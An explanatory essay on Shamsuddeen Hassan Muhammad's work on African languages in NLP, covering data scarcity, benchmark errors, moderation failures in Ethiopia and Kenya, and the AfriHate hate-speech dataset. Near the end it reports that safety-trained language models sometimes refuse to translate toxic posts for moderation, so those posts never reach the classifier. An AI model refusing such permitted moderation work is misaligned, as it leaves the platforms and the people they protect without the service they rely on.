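# Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad on the neglect of African languages in AI safety and content moderation

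## Who Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad is and what he argues

Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad is a Nigerian computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language, for Hausa and other African languages. His web page lists him as a Google DeepMind Academic Fellow and Advanced Research Fellow at Imperial College London, and an assistant professor at Bayero University in Kano, northern Nigeria. According to his CV, he has taught at Bayero since 2012 and finished a doctorate at the University of Porto in 2023 on sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of feeling or attitude in a text. He co-founded HausaNLP, a research group for Hausa, and founded the Arewa Data Science Academy, which trains students for free. In March 2026 he was general chair of the *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (AfricaNLP) in Rabat.

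Muhammad is concerned about failures such as Facebook's automatic translation of a friend's birth announcement. The friend wrote in Hausa that his wife had given birth, and the translation read "my prostitute gave birth". Muhammad told the story to Ravindran (2023) for *AI often mangles African languages*, an article in *Science*, and he still uses a version of it in talks, in which *Mun sami karuwa*, "we got new baby", becomes "We got prostitute". Spelling probably explains the error. In standard Hausa, *ƙaruwa*, with a hooked k, means an increase and so a new child, while *karuwa*, with a plain k, means a prostitute, and many people leave out the hook when they type. A Hausa speaker knows from the context which word the writer meant.

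Muhammad and his co-authors argue that language models handle African languages badly because there is little digital text to train them on, and much of it is of poor quality. Social media moderation and chatbot safeguards depend on these models, so they work worse in Hausa or Amharic than in English, and the people who speak those languages are harmed as a result. To remedy this, they propose having local people collect and label data.

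### How the parts connect

Hausa is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text or labelled data for training and testing software, even though many people speak it. Ravindran puts the number of speakers at 60 to 80 million, while *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety training in Hausa, puts it above 200 million.

The shortage first matters in pretraining, when developers train a language model on very large amounts of text, mostly from the web. The model learns most of what it knows about a language at this stage. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one purpose. For example, they can turn it into a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories such as hateful, abusive or neutral. This requires annotators, people who label the examples. Platforms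 use classifiers in content moderation, to help decide which posts to remove, restrict or leave up.

Safety training is also fine-tuning, with examples that teach a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers can add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes one trained on data in ten African languages. All of these methods need examples in the language concerned and a base model that already works to some degree in that language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, describes a cycle in which sparse pretraining data limits what safety training can achieve, while poor tests make the shortfall hard to measure.

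Muhammad made some of this case himself in the 2023 interview, where he talked about moderation, and the rest comes from team papers. Ravindran reports that Twitter could automatically block offensive tweets in English but not in African languages, and Muhammad said that nobody even had a data set for teaching a model to recognise hate in them. Users often had to retweet a hateful post to get it flagged and taken down. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), which has 27 authors, makes the fuller case on moderation. It attributes the failures of moderation mainly to the lack of good data in local languages and to the exclusion of local communities from collecting data, labelling it and moderating. The claims about the safety of language models come from team papers of 2026, such as the Hausa study, whose contributors work at Bayero and Imperial, among other places.

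His own longest statement is *The Illusion of Inclusion* (Muhammad, 2025), a talk for Microsoft Research in October 2025. He argued that language models misrepresent African languages even as African NLP grows quickly. The slides are about representation. AfriHate appears once, in a list of selected works, and the closest reference to safety is a line about cultural errors leading to harmful stereotypes. The talk covers the early part of his argument, on data and models, under the headings of pretraining data, evaluation data and culture.

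### Pretraining data

According to one of the slides, about 30% of the world's languages are African, but they account for only 0.05% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. The slide cites Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages, for the 30% figure. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares a share of languages with a share of text, and many of Africa's 2,000 or more languages have few speakers. Using Africa's share of the world's population instead would not narrow the gap much, because nearly a fifth of all people live there.

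The shortage of text has historical and commercial causes. Jade Abbott, a co-founder of the volunteer research network Masakhane, told Ravindran that colonial rule discouraged Africans from using their own languages, above all in writing. Graham Neubig, an NLP researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the same article that large technology companies have little commercial incentive to work on low-resource languages.

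Muhammad also reports that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into short pieces for a model to process, cover three of Africa's 23 writing systems: Latin, Arabic and Geʽez, the script of Amharic. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 language models of various sizes, which together supported 41 African languages. Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were the only ones that every model supported.

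Muhammad relies on an audit he co-wrote with several dozen others to judge the quality of the text that does exist. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined 205 samples, each covering one language in one of five large web collections. Volunteers marked up to 100 lines from each as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences, and in 87, less than half of the material was usable. In one collection, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

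These findings concern low-resource languages in general, though the slides present them as findings about African languages. The list of the poorest includes eleven African languages, such as Somali, Oromo and Wolof, but minority languages of Europe and several Asian languages also did badly. The auditors deliberately chose the smallest collections and could not always find a speaker, so their percentages are rough and do not describe the web as a whole.

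Averages dominated by English and a few other big languages help explain why such problems went unnoticed. In mC4, one of the collections, 93% of sentences were correct when the auditors weighted each language by its size, but only 72% when they weighted all languages equally. Cleaning the data afterwards doesn't easily solve the problem either. When the auditors filtered another collection with a better language detector, the share of genuine Lingala rose from 8% to 80%, but the set shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably too few to build anything on.

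Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether bad text makes a worse model, using 21 languages and a translation model trained on two of the audited collections and similar data. The rank correlation between a language's share of correct sentences and the quality of its translations was 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the amount multiplied by the share of correct sentences. A correlation over 21 languages is modest evidence, but it fits Muhammad's argument and suggests that the quantity of text matters at least as much as its quality.

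Muhammad centres this part of the talk on "representation washing", a phrase from the same paper. A data set that lists hundreds of languages can give researchers a sense of progress and growing fairness even when its contents for many of them are junk. A model trained on junk also does badly, which can lead people to conclude that the language is harder for machines than it is. In both cases, effort goes elsewhere. Abbott had a similar worry about Meta's 2022 translation model, which covered 200 languages, more than 50 of them African, and in her account did poorly on some. She told Ravindran that such an announcement makes the problem sound solved to outsiders.

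### Evaluation data

A bad test can hide a bad model. FLORES is a widely used test of machine translation, made of English sentences from Wikipedia with translations into some 200 languages. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had native speakers go through the two public parts, known as dev and devtest, and correct what was wrong. Muhammad was one of the ten authors. The share of sentences that needed at least one correction varied a great deal:

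| Language | dev (997 sentences) | devtest (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | – | 8.2% |

Some of the Hausa mistakes were serious. The translation rendered the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood word for word as "planned parents". Hooked letters were often missing, which probably also explains the birth announcement. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that a machine had produced many of the Hausa sentences, because several wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate. They found few exact matches, but Google's system may have changed since.

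Muhammad concludes that the field has misreported model performance on these languages for years. The slide also lists Sesotho where the paper has Northern Sotho, a related but separate language. His conclusion is plausible for the Hausa dev set. For the other sets, the table does not support a conclusion that strong, because more than three quarters of the sentences needed no change and the number of corrected sentences does not show how much any system's score would change on the corrected test. The work does show that FLORES's quality checks, which included professional reviewers, missed errors that literate native speakers caught. The authors therefore recommend that native speakers take part in every stage of a translation project.

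### Culture

A model can write passable Hausa and still answer questions about life in Kano poorly. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measures this by putting the same 500 questions about everyday topics, such as street food, school and family weekends, to language models and to people in 16 countries and regions. Muhammad was one of its 22 authors. Usually five native speakers of the local language answered each question, and a model scored a point if its reply contained any of their answers.

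One of his slides gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a score of about 79% on American culture and only 12% on "Amharic/Hausa". Those figures are actually averages over all the models tested in the paper, 79.2% for the United States and 12.2% for Ethiopia; the average for Northern Nigeria was 21.2%. GPT-4 itself scored 83.2% on questions about the United States, 45.9% on Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 25.9% on Ethiopia in Amharic. The slide therefore understates GPT-4's scores, especially in Hausa, but the model still scored 57 points lower on Ethiopia than on the United States.

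The slide also states that models do better in English than in the local languages. On average that holds for low-resource languages, but the Hausa results are mixed. GPT-4 scored 45.9% on Northern Nigeria when asked in Hausa and 37.7% when asked in English, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also did better in Hausa. Weaker models pulled the Hausa average down. Aya-23, a multilingual model, scored 5.2% in Hausa and 29.8% in English. For Ethiopia, GPT-4 did far better in English, scoring 46.0%. Poor language ability and poor local knowledge look like separate deficits, and a model can have either without the other.

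Some of the gap may come from the scoring. The program compares word forms, and Myung and colleagues warn that it can miss correct answers when a word varies. Annotators in Northern Nigeria also chose "I don't know" more often than anyone else, nearly twice per question, which leaves fewer agreed answers to match. But the errors suggest a real lack of knowledge. Reviewers judged 48% of a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypical, often because the model named a traditional dish or festival when the question did not call for one.

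These results are from 2024, and the GPT-4 version dates from November 2023. They show how uneven performance was at the time, but models have improved a lot since then, so the scores don't show how well a current model does in Hausa.

### The remedy in the talk

One of Muhammad's last slides reads, "Before we scale up models, we must scale up languages." He wants cleaner and more varied pretraining text, reliable tests and more work led by communities such as Masakhane. He also argues that making a model larger doesn't make up for a lack of suitable data. His example is AfroXLMR-Social, a small model that he and colleagues trained further on social media posts and news in 19 African languages. According to the slides, it consistently beat GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3 on African-language tasks. The models it was compared with are now old, so the comparison would need repeating.

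Muhammad had reached a similar view through his doctoral work. When he began in 2018, researchers studying sentiment in African languages relied on data translated from English. He told Ravindran that this data did not represent the culture and values of people in his community in Nigeria. He and a group of volunteers labelled about 30,000 tweets in each of Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. By 2023 he had moved from studying sentiment in general to studying hate, hoping that the same kind of data would let software detect it on social media.

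## How social media moderation fails in African languages

In AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues say content moderation in the Global South fails in three ways. Many places have no moderation at all. Elsewhere, platforms censor harmless posts because software matches keywords out of context. Moderation also tends to focus on high-profile people and overlook large hate campaigns against minorities. The team mainly blames the shortage of good local-language data and the exclusion of local communities.

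The abstract describes these failures as documented, but the main text gives no examples. It cites studies of how hate speech spreads on Twitter in African countries, not of how Twitter responded. Most of the evidence for the charges therefore has to come from other sources.

### One post, step by step

Platforms differ, but typically software identifies a post's language, and then a keyword filter or a classifier checks the text. A human reviewer looks at some of the posts that software or users have flagged. The platform decides what to do with the post, and the author can appeal. For example, a post from Kano, in Hausa with some English mixed in, might greet someone as *aboki*.

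A platform needs to know a post's language to choose the right word list, classifier or reviewer. Muhammad and colleagues report that language identification tools are often inaccurate for African languages, especially on social media. One reason is code-mixing, the use of several languages in one post, for which no single label is right. Another is digraphia, the writing of one language in more than one script. Moroccan Arabic, for example, appears in both Arabic and Latin letters, and a tool trained mostly on one script may not recognise the language in the other. Location isn't enough to identify the language either, because people in the same town speak different languages. The team trained its own identifier. Twitter's interface for researchers supported only two African languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, though its moderators may have had other tools.

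If the software identifies the Kano post as English, an English classifier will process text that is mostly Hausa. Newer language models can also make mistakes with mixed text. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes research in six African countries in which a single Yoruba word in an English prompt could produce a partial mistranslation or an unrelated answer. Chamisa runs a company that builds moderation tools for African languages, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

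Another difficulty is that the word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A filter built on southern usage would flag it even as a friendly greeting. Muhammad and colleagues ran into this problem when they used hateful and abusive keywords to search for Hausa tweets. In a pilot round of labelling, most of the tweets were neutral. This is the paper's best evidence for the criticism of keyword filtering, although it comes from the team's own search and not from a platform's filter.

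Keyword filters also miss hate that uses ordinary words. During Ethiopia's Tigray war, Facebook users called a Tigrayan professor a "snake", and the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer". No platform could block those words without removing many posts about animals, farming and illness.

A classifier can do better because it takes the whole sentence into account, but a weak one still flags harmless posts and misses hateful ones. Suppose 10 posts in every 1,000 are hateful, and a classifier catches eight of them but also flags 5% of the harmless posts. It will flag about 58 posts, of which 50 are harmless, and miss two hateful ones. If the platform raises the score required for removal, it spares more harmless posts but lets more hate through. Lowering the score does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the platform needs a better classifier or better reviewers.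 The same lack of data can therefore lead to both absent moderation and censorship. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models trained on their own data to remove posts automatically, and say that native or near-native speakers should stay involved.

Human reviewers often don't know the language either. Bereket Tsegay, who speaks Amharic, reviewed videos at TikTok's hub in Kenya, including videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. As Chamisa retells his account, first published in the *Christian Science Monitor* in March 2026, Tsegay usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had. This in effect left the decision to the users who reported videos. A group that disliked a speaker could get a harmless video removed, while a hateful video could stay up if its audience agreed with it.

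Minko (2025), in *Leveraging AI-Driven Tools for Capacity Building in Crisis Response*, describes a similar problem on smaller African platforms. Reviewers without local knowledge struggle to tell political grievances from extremist rhetoric, so they either remove too much or do too little. Minko gives little data for this, but one would expect it from Tsegay's account.

An appeal can correct such mistakes only if the second reviewer understands the post better than the first did. Chamisa adds that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain moderation decisions to the users affected. A platform can hardly do this if it doesn't know what language the post is in.

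### Missed incitement in Ethiopia

Facebook's failure to catch incitement during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022 is well documented. Ethiopia's federal government and its allies were fighting the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which had governed the northern region of Tigray. Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, recounts that a viral Facebook post in 2021 identified his ethnicity and alleged that he had links with the TPLF. Some commenters urged readers to act quickly, complaining that such posts only warned him. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

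Users had posted his photo and address along with calls for his death, according to *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, an update from Foxglove, a British group that supports his son's lawsuit. Foxglove says Facebook ignored the son's pleas to remove the posts.

Some of the strongest evidence about moderation comes from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Amnesty International (2023) drew on them in *A Death Sentence for My Father*. In one from 2021, Meta put Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and rated its own capacity to deal with violent and inciting content there at zero out of three. In another, an employee acknowledged that the company lacked human reviewers for Ethiopia before the 2021 elections. Meta did not translate its community standards into Amharic until 2020, after the murder of the Oromo singer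 Hachalu Hundessa set off a surge of online incitement and mob violence.

Amnesty also found that Meta could moderate only four of Ethiopia's 85 languages. A few large languages account for most speakers, so the share of Ethiopians without moderation may have been much smaller than the share of languages. A commission of United Nations experts on Ethiopia likewise found signs that Facebook had responded too slowly and had too few staff, poor language capabilities and too little investment.

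This evidence supports the first charge in AfriHate well, along with the part of the third about campaigns against minorities. It fits less well with the claim that moderation centres on high-profile people, at least if that means platforms police those people's posts more closely. Abiy's July 2021 post about "weeds" and "cancer" was still on Facebook in October 2023, by which time users had shared it more than 8,000 times.

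The Ethiopian evidence also points to a cause that AfriHate leaves out. Amnesty mainly blames Facebook's ranking system, which it says promoted inflammatory posts because they kept people active. From 2018 the company ranked posts by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". In an internal document, probably from 2020, a comment counted ten times as much as a reshare, and posts that make people angry tend to attract comments. In 2019 an employee tested a limit on resharing and reported that it reduced several harms, including the spread of calls to violence, but also lowered the measure. A note from April 2020 discussed steps milder than removal, meant for crises such as Ethiopia's. According to the note, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to apply them broadly, and the company would not launch them if they lowered the measure too much.

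Better Amharic or Tigrinya data would have helped Facebook find hateful posts, but it would not have changed what the company chose to promote. A shortage of data also does not explain why posts stayed up after people had reported them. The other cause AfriHate gives, the exclusion of local communities, explains this better. Meta's "Trusted Partner" programme gave selected civil society groups a direct channel for reporting harmful content. Gelila (a pseudonym), who worked for one of the Ethiopian partners, told Amnesty that Meta was extremely slow to react and judged posts by standards far removed from what local people understood as hate.

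### The case in Kenya

Meareg's son Abrham sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. His co-petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian on Amnesty's staff whom Facebook posts had falsely called a TPLF agent, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hate during the war. Their petition cites work by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). The Bureau and the *Observer* had reported in 2022 on Ethiopians who said that Facebook posts had led to the killing of their relatives.

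The petitioners want Meta to demote incitement and pay $1.6 billion into a fund for victims. Nothias (2026) explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that they also want it to hire enough moderators with the right languages and cultural knowledge. This last demand is close to what Muhammad and his co-authors recommend. AfriHate does not mention the case, although it covers Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya and came out more than two years after the petition.

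Meta replied that Kenya was the wrong place to sue because the company had no employees there, the alleged harm happened abroad, and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts, according to Global Freedom of Expression's summary of the ruling, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). The High Court rejected these arguments in April 2025, but its ruling concerned only whether it could hear the case. It referred the case to a bench of at least three judges. One of the questions for them is whether a platform's AI systems discriminate between regions of the world.

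Foxglove reports that Meta then took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, when Meta was to argue against the petitioners' request to add new evidence. Almost four years after the filing, the High Court had not ruled on the allegations themselves.

The leaked documents show that Meta's moderation in Ethiopia was weak and that people inside the company knew it. The claims that the posts led to Meareg's death and that Facebook's ranking spread those particular posts remain allegations. The timing suggests a link between the posts and the killing, and Amnesty International (2023), in a press release for its report, quotes Meareg's son as saying he knew the posts would be a death sentence. But proving the link would require evidence about who the killers were and what they had read.

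Amnesty concludes that Meta contributed to abuses against Tigrayans, but it applied United Nations principles on business and human rights and did not assess liability under Kenyan law. Amnesty also has a formal stake in the case as an interested party. The United Nations commission was more cautious, saying that the full extent to which online hate had contributed to the violence needed further independent investigation. Meta told Amnesty that it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with the findings and that Ethiopia was a priority country, but gave no fuller answer because of the lawsuit. Amnesty acknowledges that Meta improved its classifiers for Ethiopian languages and limited resharing during the war, though it considers these steps too late and too small.

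### A wrongful removal in Kenya

There is much less evidence of censorship. In February 2025, Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts on TikTok in Swahili, mostly about politics, found his account gone without warning or explanation. He appealed and got it back, but Chamisa reports that he never learned why TikTok had removed or restored it. AfriHate does not cite this case either, but it happened only about two months before the paper appeared at a conference.

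That TikTok restored the account suggests the removal was a mistake. The story doesn't show that a keyword or the use of Swahili played any part, and Swahili is one of the African languages that language models support best. The case is therefore better evidence of the lack of explanation than of keyword censorship. The example of *aboki* and the arithmetic of weak classifiers make such censorship likely, but they don't show how often it happens.

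TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second, and attributes most of the removals to automated systems. Its figures don't show how many of the videos were in African languages or how many removals were wrong.

### What the platforms disclose

TikTok told the *Christian Science Monitor* that it combines technology with human moderators in many languages and keeps adding more, but declined to say which African languages its automated tools cover. Chamisa's estimate that moderation systems do not cover more than 98% of Africa's languages is based on a comparison of general language models, not a test of any platform's moderation, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

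Amnesty's count of four Ethiopian languages for Meta dates from October 2023 and may be out of date. The number of reviewers is even harder to establish, partly because Meta uses contractors. One of them, Sama, ran Meta's first review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the centre, with the loss of more than 200 jobs according to Nothias, and Sama stopped the work that March. Meta moved the moderation to another contractor, Majorel, and 183 of the former moderators sued over their dismissal. The job losses give a rough idea of the centre's size, but not of how many people there could read Oromo or Tigrinya.

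## AfriHate: hate-speech data labelled by native speakers

AfriHate is the main resource Muhammad and his co-authors have built to fill the gap in moderation data. It contains 90,437 tweets in 15 languages, and native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. The languages are Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, isiXhosa, Yorùbá, isiZulu, Algerian Arabic and Moroccan Arabic. Muhammad shares first authorship with Idris Abdulmumin of the University of Pretoria.

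A few hate-speech datasets for African languages already existed, so Muhammad's remark in 2023 that nobody had one was too strong. He had co-authored one the year before, on hatred of the Fulani in Nigeria. But most of the earlier datasets used only two labels or didn't record which group a post attacked.

AfriHate's method comes from two earlier sentiment datasets, NaijaSenti (2022) for Nigerian languages and AfriSenti (2023) for 14 African languages. Muhammad was also first author on both. For these datasets, the team worked out how to find tweets in languages that Twitter's search tools didn't recognise, and had native speakers label the tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

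### Collecting the tweets

The tweets date from 2012 to 2023, and the team gathered them before Twitter ended free access for researchers. They searched by keyword, hashtag, user account, location and common short words. To build the keyword lists, Muhammad and colleagues first asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words. They then contacted social media influencers, who asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. The team also added words from two existing lists, which native speakers checked. They ended up with 626 keywords for Kinyarwanda and 36 for Swahili.

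Some languages needed other methods. Native speakers collected all the Kinyarwanda and Twi tweets by hand, some from public figures who often posted hateful or abusive content. For Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili, the team also relabelled tweets from older datasets, including the negative Swahili tweets in AfriSenti.

The searches still turned up too little hate speech in several languages, partly because of words like *aboki*. For eight languages, the team therefore added a first pass in which annotators picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from separate pools. Several annotators then labelled the selected tweets.

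### Labelling them

Researchers often buy labels from crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where anyone who signs up can do small tasks for pay. These sites have hardly any workers who speak the languages in AfriHate, so the team recruited and trained native speakers. It paid them more than the minimum wage and appointed a native speaker for each language to check the quality of the work.

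Whether an insult counts as hate or abuse depends on its target. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023, since updated), a collection of tests for African languages, includes a Yorùbá tweet that means "these igbo people are brainless". The insult is ordinary, but it attacks an ethnic group, so the tweet counts as hate. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it as abuse when given only the definitions, and as hate after seeing five labelled examples.

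Annotators marked each hateful tweet with one or more of six targets: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or other. Including politics makes the hate label broader than many readers would expect. Politics accounts for 1,096 of the 1,268 hateful tweets in Kinyarwanda and 2,251 of the 2,940 in Tigrinya. One Yorùbá tweet labelled as hate merely insults everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party. A classifier trained on such examples could flag rude criticism of a government, which is a particular concern in countries where the government wants to suppress that criticism.

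Three or four people labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its final label. The AfriHate paper doesn't explain how ties between four annotators were resolved. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which Muhammad co-wrote, reports that ties counted as hate in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá. A tweet in those languages can therefore be labelled hate even if half its annotators chose another label.

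### How far the annotators agreed

The team measured agreement with a score that corrects for chance. Two people who picked labels at random from k options would agree on 1/k of the posts, or a third with three labels. The score is (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), so random picking gives 0 and full agreement gives 1.

AfriHate's agreement scores run from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. With three labels, this means that pairs of native speakers agreed on about 64% of posts in Somali and Tigrinya, and about 87% in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu.

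Preselecting posts can raise agreement, because people tend to pick clear cases. Muhammad and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the high scores in Hausa and isiZulu. Agreement averages about 0.73 in the eight languages with preselected posts and 0.58 in the other seven, although the two groups differ in other ways too.

The score can also overstate agreement when most tweets fall into one class. In Twi it is 0.75, which means pairs of annotators agreed on 83% of tweets. But 84% of the Twi tweets ended up in the abusive class, and two people labelling at random in the final proportions would agree 72% of the time. Correcting for that chance agreement would lower the score to about 0.40.

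Seven of the languages, including Hausa, had three annotators in total. Three people can't represent the views of all Hausa speakers on what counts as hateful, and the team acknowledges that no group of annotators could cover every perspective. The team published each person's labels so that others could study the disagreements. Belay and colleagues have since done so for 14 of the languages, grouping annotators who tend to agree with one another and training a model to predict each group's label. They report that this works better than training on the majority label alone. However, they still score the model against the majority label, so the result shows that information about disagreement helps predict the majority view, and minority views get no more weight in the test.

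### How well classifiers do

AfriHate reports its results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), usually multiplied by 100, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. The weak classifier described earlier caught eight of ten hateful posts but also flagged 50 harmless ones, so its recall is 80%, its precision 14% and its F1 about 24. Macro F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

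The best system in the paper was AfroXLMR-76L, a small model pretrained with a focus on African languages. After fine-tuning on the tweets of all 15 languages together, it reached an average macro F1 of 78.16. That average excludes Swahili, the language it scored highest on; including Swahili raises it to 79.03. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 62.69 over all 15 languages when prompted with only instructions and definitions, and 71.71 with 20 labelled examples added. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached about 59 with 20 examples.

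The gap was widest in Hausa, the language of Muhammad's own community. A version of the small model trained only on Hausa scored 80.45 on the hate class, against 40.77 for GPT-4o with 20 examples. In Somali, GPT-4o scored higher on the hate class, at 44.91 against 30.77.

Averages can hide a failure on one class, and Yorùbá is the clearest case:

| System, tested on Yorùbá | Abuse | Hate | Neutral | Macro F1 |
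|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroXLMR-76L, trained on Yorùbá | 84.24 | 6.90 | 80.95 | 57.36 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, trained on all languages | 84.03 | 11.76 | 82.44 | 59.41 |
| GPT-4o, 20 examples | 81.56 | 53.01 | 79.88 | 71.48 |

The model trained on Yorùbá averaged 57.36. It was good at two classes but nearly useless at identifying hate speech, the class a moderator would care about most. The dataset has only 150 hateful Yorùbá tweets. According to the team, every test set has at least 100 posts from each class, which would leave no more than 50 for training and tuning. The shortage of examples can't fully explain the result, because isiZulu has only 147 hateful tweets and its model scored 68.79 on that class.

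Chance probably played a part too. The scores for the two small models in the table come from a single training run. Over five runs, the model trained on Yorùbá averaged 72.35. If its scores on abuse and neutral posts stayed about the same, it must have averaged around 52 on hate, close to GPT-4o's score. With so few examples, a model may learn to recognise hate in one run and hardly learn to in another, and a platform that trained its classifier only once might not notice which had happened.

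*AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025), which Muhammad also co-authored, describes the model he praised in his talk. The model is an older relative of AfroXLMR-76L with further training, which raised its Yorùbá score on AfriHate from 53.44 to 77.90, by far the largest gain in any language. A model scores roughly in the low 50s when it handles the two common classes well but misses nearly all the hate. However, much of the gain may come from a baseline that was low by chance, since Muhammad and colleagues had averaged 72.15 over five runs with the same starting model.

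AfroXLMR-Social averaged 68.8 on AfriHate, compared with 63.5 for GPT-4o prompted without examples. Ojo and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o five examples raised its score to 69.3, slightly above AfroXLMR-Social. Their own fine-tuned small model scored 77.2, so the case for training on local data doesn't depend on AfroXLMR-Social's results.

All of these results, including those published in 2025, are for models from 2024, so the small models may since have lost their lead. Repeating the test would be cheap, since running GPT-4o on all of AfroBench cost about $2,500. However, AfriHate has been public since early 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels.

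### How the sample differs from real traffic

Searching by keyword favours hate speech that uses known slurs. A post calling a Tigrayan professor a snake would turn up only if "snake" was on the keyword list. The data are also all short texts from one platform, while the killings in Ethiopia involved Facebook and much of the Kenyan moderation described earlier dealt with TikTok videos. A classifier trained on AfriHate may not work as well on Facebook posts or TikTok videos.

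The share of hateful posts in AfriHate is also unrealistically high, ranging from 3% in Yorùbá to 58% in Tigrinya. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets drawn from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful across eight large languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa.

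The share of posts that are hateful makes a big difference to how useful a classifier is. If half the posts are hateful, which is close to the share in AfriHate's Amharic and Oromo sets, the same weak classifier, which finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, has an F1 on hate of about 86. If only 0.29% are hateful, its F1 is about 8. AfriHate can still show which of two systems is better at telling hate from abuse, but its scores are a poor guide to how many mistakes either would make on a live platform.

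Tonneau and colleagues found this problem in practice. No classifier they tried could catch most of the hate without also flagging many harmless tweets, and the results were particularly poor outside the European languages. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, caught much of the hate but was usually wrong when it flagged something. Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that didn't attack a group. AfriHate's separate label for abuse should help, since a classifier with only two labels can't learn the difference.

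### Translating into English instead

A platform might not need training data in Hausa if software can translate a post into English and run an English classifier on the translation. Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested this idea at Meta on toxic posts in 17 languages. They measured the chance that a system scores a random toxic post higher than a random harmless one, so a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

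Translation beat the best ready-made classifier in 13 of 16 languages, but in four of those 13 (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) both systems scored below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. None of the 16 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa.

The closer comparison for AfriHate is with classifiers trained on the same kind of data as the test posts, which existed for seven languages. Translation scored higher in three of these, tied to two decimal places in two, and scored lower in Spanish and Russian. Its largest lead was in Amharic, at 0.99 against 0.88. That result is a real challenge to the argument for local training data, but it rests on 1,501 posts in one language. It is also surprising because the translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did much worse than GPT-4o at translating from African languages in Ojo and colleagues' tests. Somebody should repeat the test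 before a platform relies on the result.

Bell and colleagues found that the benefit of translation grows with translation quality and the amount of text available in the language. They warn that the approach could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) compared averages for three models from 2024 and 2025 by region, and Africa came last on every task, including translation. Translation errors can also make harmless posts look abusive, as with the Hausa birth announcement, which would have reached an English classifier as a post about a prostitute.

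Language models with safety training also sometimes refuse to translate toxic posts, so those posts never reach the classifier. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for translation, and it then translated every post in a sample checked by people. Detection improved as a result, but mostly in well-resourced languages.

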